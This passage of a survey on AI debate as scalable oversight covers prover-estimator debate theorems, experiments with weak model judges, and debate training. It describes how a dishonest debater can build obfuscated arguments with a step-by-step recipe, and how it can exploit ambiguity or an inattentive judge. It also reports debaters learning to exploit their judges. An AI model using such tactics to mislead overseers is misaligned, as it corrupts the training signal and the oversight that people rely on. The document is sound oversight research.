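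The other difficulty is length, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges. If the version people can check takes the square of the number of steps the model needs, a million steps become a trillion. The theorem still applies because the growth is polynomial, but Alice can't write a record that long in practice. For a judgment learned from training data, the version people can check might be as long as the data.

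One remedy is for Alice to write a short argument in steps that only an AI system can judge, and to expand only the step that Bob disputes. This works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol for such arguments.

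## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and prover-estimator debate

In the 2023 theory, an honest Bob wins because he can run the whole computation himself and find Alice's first wrong line. People who argue in ordinary language often can't check an argument this way. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could identify the flawed step.

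### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the researchers' goal as a procedure that gets correct answers out of experts even when the judge is not an expert. People played all the roles. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string, and another defended a wrong one. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

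At first the dishonest debaters won with simple tricks. They avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant. New rules dealt with these tricks by making each debater state a set of claims and then continuing the debate on just one of them. The rules also let a debater cross-examine the other side by questioning an opponent's teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate and so couldn't adjust the answer to what came later.

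The rules didn't stop what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments split into so many steps that neither debater can find the flawed one. They give a recipe for making them:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it is substantial enough to help your case if it is false and the judge accepts it.
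3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Repeat the procedure on the claims you now have to defend.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A version in formal logic shows how hard the flaw can be to find. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. She can split each claim using a new statement of the same kind, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false.

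### Why the expert can't find the error

An expert often knows the answer for reasons unrelated to the steps of the opponent's argument. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see a clean way to solve the one being debated. The dishonest argument uses a messier method, so the expert's solution shows only that its conclusion is wrong, not which step is flawed.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false. But a debater who could reliably say which one, for any X, could use that to factor RSA-2048.

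A judge might distrust this argument after noticing that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments offered no similar reason for suspicion. The honest debater could only say that there was an error somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a correct argument.

Honest arguments were also long. Two had already reached around 30 statements each before half of the argument was written out. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater.

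Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. But Barnes said in reply to a reader that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that the tactic works on some capable people, but not how often it would work between AI systems.

### One flaw among a hundred

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, of which 99 are true, and Bob has to choose one to dispute. If he can only guess, he finds the flaw 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, Alice defends a true statement and wins, so training would reinforce the false answer.

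If Alice splits every subclaim into 100 smaller ones, Bob has to guess correctly twice, and his chance of finding the flaw falls to 1 in 10,000. With three levels, it falls to 1 in a million. The judge could check every step instead, but then there would be no need for a debate.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time could then justify only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time using random numbers. Most experts believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE, the class that debate had seemed able to cover in 2018.

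Doubly efficient debate doesn't remove the problem, because it requires Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that for a programmer, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. If Alice instead writes a shorter argument and expands only the steps Bob disputes, a flaw in the other steps can go undetected.

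### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of DeepMind published a protocol for such cases with Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

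1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's latest estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains an amount proportional to the difference and Bob loses it. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him. If she said "about right", nobody gains anything.
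5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that verdict.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. Bob might lie about the main question and keep his later estimates consistent with the lie, but eventually he has to give truthful estimates or be judged by the human. An honest Alice then wins more in that one round than she lost in all the earlier ones combined. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob rates her answer as more probable.

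Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare obfuscation to a programmer submitting all the code for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer likely can't either. In the older protocols, the reviewer had to point to a bug. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer has to show that those probabilities are unreasonable, perhaps by supplying tests.

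### The hundred subclaims again

Suppose Bob faces the same 100 subclaims. He knows that the conclusion is false and that one subclaim is wrong, but not which one, so he gives each a probability of 0.99.

If Bob treats the subclaims as independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is low enough to make the conclusion doubtful, but it doesn't match his first estimate of close to 0%. Alice could earn a reward by saying that the first estimate was too low.

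Bob avoids this by letting his estimates depend on one another. He gives the first subclaim 99%. If the first is true, he gives the second 98/99, because the flaw must then be in one of the other 99. He continues this way, and if the first 99 are true, he gives the last one 0%. Each subclaim still has a 99% chance of being true overall, but the conclusion now has a 0% chance, as he said.

Alice now has to choose a subclaim and say in which direction 0.99 is wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her best guess is "too low", since most of the subclaims are true. In 99 cases out of 100 she is right and gains 0.01. In the remaining case she has picked the flawed subclaim and loses 0.99. Her average gain is

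0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

"Too high" also gives an average of zero. Alice could profit only by knowing something about the subclaims that Bob's estimates leave out.

Alice might know where the flaw is when Bob doesn't. She could then choose that subclaim, say that 0.99 was too high, and gain 0.99 while defending a false conclusion. When a reader raised this, Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and skills, such as two copies of one model. He also suggested letting Bob see Alice's thoughts. A much stronger or very different Alice could still hide things from him.

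### What the theorem guarantees

The original theorem contained an error, and the researchers published a corrected version in July 2026. It uses four quantities:

- q, the number of subclaims into which Alice splits a claim.
- d, the number of levels of subclaims.
- ρ, the stability of the argument. If none of Bob's estimates for the subclaims is off by more than some amount e, the resulting estimate for the claim they support is off by at most ρ × e.
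- η, a margin that can be as small as one likes, though a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob.

**Completeness:** if Alice knows the correct answer to the question and to every subclaim, and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, an honest strategy earns her on average at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

however powerful Bob is.

**Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

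P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

If Alice gives the right answer 60% of the time, she therefore receives at most 60% of the honest reward, plus the margin. The soundness result holds even if her argument is unstable and neither debater can determine whether the subclaims are true.

A second theorem applies this to training, where Alice chooses a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. If Alice can support almost all her correct answers with stable arguments whose steps she knows to be true, she earns the most reward by answering almost every question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, because the reward would stay below a known level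 if she had no such arguments.

These guarantees concern averages. A judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

### When the stability assumption fails

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, so the conclusion is true too. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates that an honest Bob gave against the flawed argument, 99% for each subclaim and 0% for the conclusion. Alice can pick any subclaim and correctly say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01 even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

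In this argument ρ is 100, because an error of one percentage point in each subclaim can add up to 100 points in the conclusion. To make up for such small gains, the stakes would have to rise a hundredfold at each level, and the reward for an honest answer to the original question would become tiny in comparison. The table shows this for three levels of subclaims, using the definition of ρ and with the largest possible reward in the last round set to 1.

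| The conclusion follows if | ρ | Guaranteed reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 subclaims are true | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least 90 of the 100 are true | about 9 | about 1 in 6,800 |
| At least 51 of the 100 are true | 2 | 1 in 16 |

With the first kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof in which every step has to be right, honesty would hardly affect what the model learns. The 2025 version of the theorem required errors to shrink by half at each level. The corrected version allows errors to grow, but the guaranteed reward falls quickly as they do.

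Barnes raised this in a comment on the 2025 announcement. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, and that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Judges can already avoid accepting false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but then they also reject the true arguments that look the same.

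Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. He added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect them. This question matters beyond this protocol because UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Barnes is right about what the protocol can't do, but the soundness result is still better than rejecting every suspicious argument. It lets Alice get credit for a long argument that has enough redundancy, which she couldn't get from a judge who rejected all long arguments.

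### Independent evidence

Alice can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and relying on the majority. For instance, a researcher asking whether caffeine helps students learn could use many studies, so that no single one decides the result. Scientists already do a similar test when they leave one study out of an analysis to see whether the conclusion changes.

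Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that this works if the evidence is sufficiently independent, but the protocol can't check that condition. Suppose 60 of 100 studies used the same faulty memory test. A majority vote would count the fault 60 times, and the argument would look stable while supporting a false conclusion. Stability is normally needed only so that honest answers can win. When stability comes from voting, safety also depends on the evidence being independent. A human judge would have to decide whether the studies share a source of error, perhaps after a further debate, and how to do this in general is an open question.

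### What Bob has to compute

The soundness result requires a Bob whose size is at most on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. Size here means the number of basic operations, each of which may include consulting Alice's own strategy. For a fixed q, this grows only polynomially with the length of the question and the number of levels, which is why the researchers describe the cost as comparable to Alice's.

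The factor 2^(3q) comes from the dependence between Bob's estimates. q subclaims can be true or false in 2^q combinations, and the proof gives Bob a probability for each combination. The factor is 32,768 with 5 subclaims, about a billion with 10, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 100. So instead of using 100 subclaims at once, Alice would have to arrange her argument differently, for example by splitting each claim into 5 subclaims over three levels, which gives her 125 statements at the bottom.

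The margin η also increases the size Bob needs to be. Alice must lose more than η by lying, so η must be smaller than the reward for honesty, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². If the reward is 1/16 and η is a hundredth of that, the factor 1/η² alone is about 2.6 million. It would be astronomically large for an argument in which every step counts.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely and looks for a way Alice could use her strategy to tell his estimates from the truth. It then corrects the estimates and repeats the search until she can no longer tell the difference. Nobody can run the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. Ordinary training would have to reach estimates of the same quality from the rewards alone.

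### How little of a debate a judge must read

Two papers from 2026 examine what else the theory requires of the people and models involved. The first, *Debate is efficient with your time*, continues DeepMind's own work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote it with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Haifa and Rutgers University.

They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the debate and the question together, to reach the right verdict every time. Their main theorem is

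PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here f is a yes-or-no problem, n is the length of its input, and DQC is the debate query complexity. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length. In words, if a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem, so can a debate in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits.

A simpler result in the paper shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one, computes the answer. As in the full-record protocol of 2023, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number and 3 more for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit would add only one bit. For the main theorem, the debaters apply the same method to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the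 computation the judge would have used to evaluate a longer debate, and Bob points to the mistake.

A judge can't do much better, because it must read at least log n bits for any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input. It would also be hard to prove that some problem needs noticeably more. If a problem in NP required log n + 6 bits, it would need circuits of at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound anyone has proved for such problems is about 5n.

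The result supports DeepMind's program, since human time is one of its largest expected costs. But a person may have to read a lot to give a one-bit answer. Deciding whether a clause in a contract is clear, for example, may require reading a page first. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. A real Bob has limited computing power and can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so he can't show it to the judge.

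### Doing without the second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* competes more directly with DeepMind's approach. Chen and colleagues, all at MIT, remove Bob and let a verifier question a single untrusted prover. Since this can't work for every computation that consults an oracle for human judgment, their theorems cover two special cases.

The first case is the robust computation, in which a few wrong answers from the oracle don't change the result, so spot checks are enough. The basic protocol works roughly as follows:

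1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question for the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover sends the verifier a short checksum of this list, which makes it hard to change the list later.
3. The prover shows by standard methods that the computation gives the claimed result if it uses the answers on the list. These methods work because the computation no longer has to consult a black box.
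4. The verifier puts a small sample of the listed questions to the real oracle.

Some versions of the protocol work even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they need more checks if later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

In the second case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and a single query is enough. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a small share of points, so lying about one value requires lying about almost all of them. Any database can be rewritten in this form, which might help check claims about a large collection of documents, but nobody knows how to rewrite human judgment this way.

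Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes. Where it is missing, a developer could add it by asking several people or rephrasing the question. This is close to the majority vote that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to make arguments stable, and it excludes the same cases. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps and one of them is false, spot checks are no better than Bob's guesses.

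The MIT protocols weaken the case for debate for robust computations, since they don't need a second model as capable as the first. But the prover still has to carry out the whole computation, so the protocols don't help with arguments that are too long to write down.

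## Testing debate with weaker models as judges

The theory of debate shows that honesty can be a winning strategy, but it doesn't show that a judge who reads a real debate will pick the right side more often. In July 2024, Kenton, Siegel and nine DeepMind colleagues, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, published a large test of this, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They had a strong language model argue before weaker ones, which stood in for human judges. Earlier experiments had mostly covered one kind of task, in which the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see.

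### Earlier experiments with a hidden text

Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Researchers hide the text from the judge but not from the debaters. This information asymmetry puts an ordinary reader at a disadvantage, so researchers can study weak judges without a superhuman AI system.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew the text to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer, but the arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, and judges still did about equally well with and without the debate.

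Later experiments went better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hired human debaters to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The human debaters were more skilled than AI ones, and using them made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

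*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, compared with 48% for those who had neither the text nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

Those are large gains, but Kenton and colleagues saw signs that they came mainly from quotations. The debaters could quote the hidden text, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. Extra rounds didn't help either, even though they let debaters expose each other's mistakes. The judges may have been using debate to find relevant passages, much as GopherCite's raters used its evidence.

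### Nine tasks and four judges

DeepMind's researchers therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see, and its only disadvantage is that it is a weaker model. They reduced every question to two possible answers and sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The whole study took about five million calls to language models.

| Task type | Source of the questions | What the judge lacks |
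|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation | The article or explanation |
| Closed | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU, school and college subjects; GSM8K, math word problems; PrOntoQA, logic puzzles; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Only ability |
| Multimodal | MMMU, college-level questions with images | Nothing, as judge and debaters are the same model |

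For GSM8K, the judge chose between two short programs, only one of which computed the right answer. For PrOntoQA, it chose between two chains of reasoning. The researchers made the false chain by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct one.

The study compared these ways of reaching a verdict:

- Direct answering: the judge answers without help. On extractive tasks, the researchers also tested judges who could read the article.
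- Consultancy: one AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the wrong one.
- Debate: two copies of the same model defend opposite answers.
- Open consultancy: the consultant defends the answer it would choose itself.
- Open debate: one debater defends the answer it would choose, and its opponent has to defend the other.

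Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All four are now far behind the best models. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and both debaters wrote at the same time. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four arguments and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judge saw the arguments but not the private reasoning the debaters wrote beforehand.

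### Judge accuracy by task type

Kenton and colleagues plotted the judges' accuracy instead of listing percentages, and tested which differences were statistically significant. The table shows which method did better. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

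| Task type | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Better | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Closed | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Multimodal | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

According to the study's main text, consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods on the multimodal task, but according to an appendix, its difference from debate is less clear because the study had only one such task.

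On closed tasks, the researchers considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Of the two informative judges, one showed a small gain, and the other's result could be chance. The gain is also weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tested four judges. If debate made no difference and the four tests were independent, at least one test would give a p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

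On extractive tasks, every judge, even a weak model, did best when it could read the article itself. Debate only partly made up for not having the article.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In a hypothetical example, a judge working alone answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it instead believes every consultant, it gets only 50 right, because half the consultants defend a wrong answer. In a debate, one debater always defends the correct answer, so the judge hears an objection to every false claim.

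The comparison with consultancy is still useful because consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably a weak baseline. They found neither a clear advantage for debate over the judge answering alone nor accuracy close to that of a judge who has read the article, either of which would be strong evidence for debate.

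### Why the hidden text made a difference

A judge that can't see the article may be able to do little more than guess. A verified quotation gives it a fact it could not have worked out, and using that fact takes little skill. On a closed task, the judge already has all the information, so a debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. To benefit, the judge has to follow the debaters' reasoning.

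The researchers examined 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't recognize the refutation. These debates therefore failed even though they met the 2018 proposal's condition that a lie be easy to refute.

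The 12 failures on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the honest debater argued poorly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. One failure was a logical error, and one involved a question that couldn't be settled without outside information.

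The way developers train models may also put debate at a disadvantage. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly and choose training methods by how well the models then do on tests of direct answering. Models have probably had much less practice at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a little training in judging would give debate an advantage over direct answering, but their study didn't test this.

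Judges did about as well with one round as with three, and examples of good judging didn't significantly help them. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them less accurate, possibly because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Many judges also favored an answer because of its position in the list, especially in debates.

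### When the AI chooses its own side

The open versions are more realistic because an AI system in training would normally defend the answer it rates highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but rejected correct choices somewhat more often.

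An example with partly invented numbers shows why this matters for training. If an AI answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly, a judge who always agrees with it gives 84 correct verdicts. If a judge in a debate rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, it still gives about 84 correct verdicts (75.6 + 8). But the judge who always agrees rewards right and wrong answers equally, so training on its verdicts would not favor right answers. Training on the debate verdicts would, because right answers win 90% of the time and wrong ones only 50%.

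The results for overall accuracy are less favorable to debate. Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, questioned the original figures in the comments on the forum post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. His comments led the researchers to discover that they had accidentally used the weak judge's answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would take. After they fixed this bug, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the strong model answering alone, and more accurate than weak judges in open debate.

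Roger saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so he wasn't surprised that it failed to catch the model's mistakes. He wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would keep arguing for what it believes, or would learn to defend whichever answer is easier to argue convincingly. Finding out requires an experiment that trains the consultant.

### The effect of stronger debaters

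Debate is supposed to become more useful as AI systems improve, so better debaters should lead to more accurate judges. The researchers tested this with one-round debates among Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which chose the best of four arguments. They gave each an Elo rating based on how often it won. If debater i has rating E_i and debater j has E_j, i should win with probability

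1 / (1 + 10^((E_j − E_i)/500)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 61% of their debates. The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending the correct answer and for defending the wrong one.

All five debaters did better when defending the correct answer. On extractive tasks, judges also reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed tasks, the ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less, perhaps because judges depended less on what debaters told them. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger and more consistent effect on QuALITY, where the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debaters' skill.

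Kenton and colleagues called their result weakly promising. However, choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. This selection is a simple way to imitate training a debater to win, so the experiment is weak evidence that debaters might become more persuasive without making judges more accurate.

### Imitating the gap between people and a superhuman system

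Each of the two ways to weaken the judge imitates only part of the problem. Hiding an article doesn't impair the judge's reasoning, and the judge would no longer be at a disadvantage if it were given the article. People overseeing a superhuman system might have every relevant document and still not understand the argument. Automatic quotation checks are also unrealistic, because no such tool could confirm a new scientific claim.

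Using a small model as the judge comes closer to reproducing a gap in ability between judge and debaters, but the size of the gap is hard to control. There is little to test if the judge is nearly as good as the debaters, and a judge that is too weak can't follow the debate, as seems to have happened with Gemma 7B. Nobody knows which of these judges people will most resemble when they supervise a superhuman system. If they resemble Gemma 7B, results on the closed tasks suggest that debate could make their verdicts worse.

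Small models also differ from people in the mistakes they make. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such difference. If this holds widely, experiments with weak model judges underestimate what debate can do for people. In the QuALITY experiments by Khan and colleagues, however, people and models both gained 28 percentage points, though the judges may have needed only the quotations.

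The debaters were unrealistic too. Developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. They were also far from superhuman and had only three turns of 150 words, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues suggested testing debaters without the honesty training, giving them tools the judge lacks and using human judges. They considered it a key uncertainty whether people can follow a superhuman system's arguments at all.

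### A later test with everything in view

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks where the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

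The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages a score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and a score for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

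| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
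| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The gains came mostly from catching wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards the model for flawed work. The size of the gain depended on the prompt, and a simpler one reduced the largest Qwen model's improvement from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

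The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs improved. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B improved, but Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B did not, even though their gap was wider. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions held in all three pairs that improved and in neither of the two that didn't. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them.

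This could explain some of DeepMind's weak results on closed tasks, where judges ignored correct objections. But Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they don't claim to have reconciled the earlier experiments, which used different tasks and formats. Stronger models may also simply satisfy both conditions more often.

Further rounds again made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a developer could lower costs by using only a proposer, one critique and a verdict. This setup resembles the planner and critic that Leike used in 2018 to explain recursive reward modeling, but it is very different from the debates in the theory, which depend on later rounds.

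*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also compared debate with three other oversight games. Elasky and colleagues note that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a fixed gap in skill. The success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

### Training models to debate

None of these comparisons involved training the debaters, although the theory's guarantees apply only after training. Kenton and colleagues called training the debaters on the judge's verdicts the most immediate next step, and hoped it would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' own ability at the task.

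Two months later, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) reported such an experiment on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. The gain is modest and comes from a hidden-text task, but it supports the idea that an opponent makes persuasion more truthful.

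According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Wells and colleagues applied debate training to harder problems in 2026. They used reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. This is another example of specification gaming, and an experiment without training would be unlikely to reveal it.

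*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard RLAIF, though the judge could still be exploited. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of human raters. The paper lists less exploitable judges as future work, along with larger training runs and tasks that no program can grade. Those are the tasks where scalable oversight would be most useful, but also where researchers can't easily check whether the judge is right.

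Panels of judges might be harder to exploit than a single judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests panels that differ in size, in how varied their judges are, and in how they combine votes. Varied judges may be less likely to share the systematic errors that a dishonest debater could exploit.

### DeepMind's unpublished experiments

Outsiders can't tell how far DeepMind has taken this work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers two years of research by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that most of the effort on amplified oversight goes into experiments with "various flavors of debate", especially recently. They say the team hasn't published this work yet, and they link to a talk about the approach and its motivation instead of results.

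They describe the aim as helping weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. The 2024 study did not test this. Until DeepMind publishes its newer experiments, that study remains its main public evidence on how well debate works, and it used 2024 models that were not trained on the judges' verdicts.

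## Human raters helped by AI

The judges in the 2024 debate study were language models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested AI help on human raters instead. The raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini were true.

DeepMind's researchers were aiming for complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together judge more accurately than either does alone. This is possible only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI judges 88 of 100 statements correctly and the person 75. If the person is right about 6 of the 12 statements the AI gets wrong, a perfect way of combining their judgments would get 94 right. But if the person accepts whatever the AI says, the pair gets 88, the same as the AI alone.

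*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams typically lost accuracy when the AI was the better judge and gained when the person was. DeepMind's researchers therefore looked for cases where people still did better than the AI, then tried to help people with those cases.

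### Fact-checking Gemini's sentences

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

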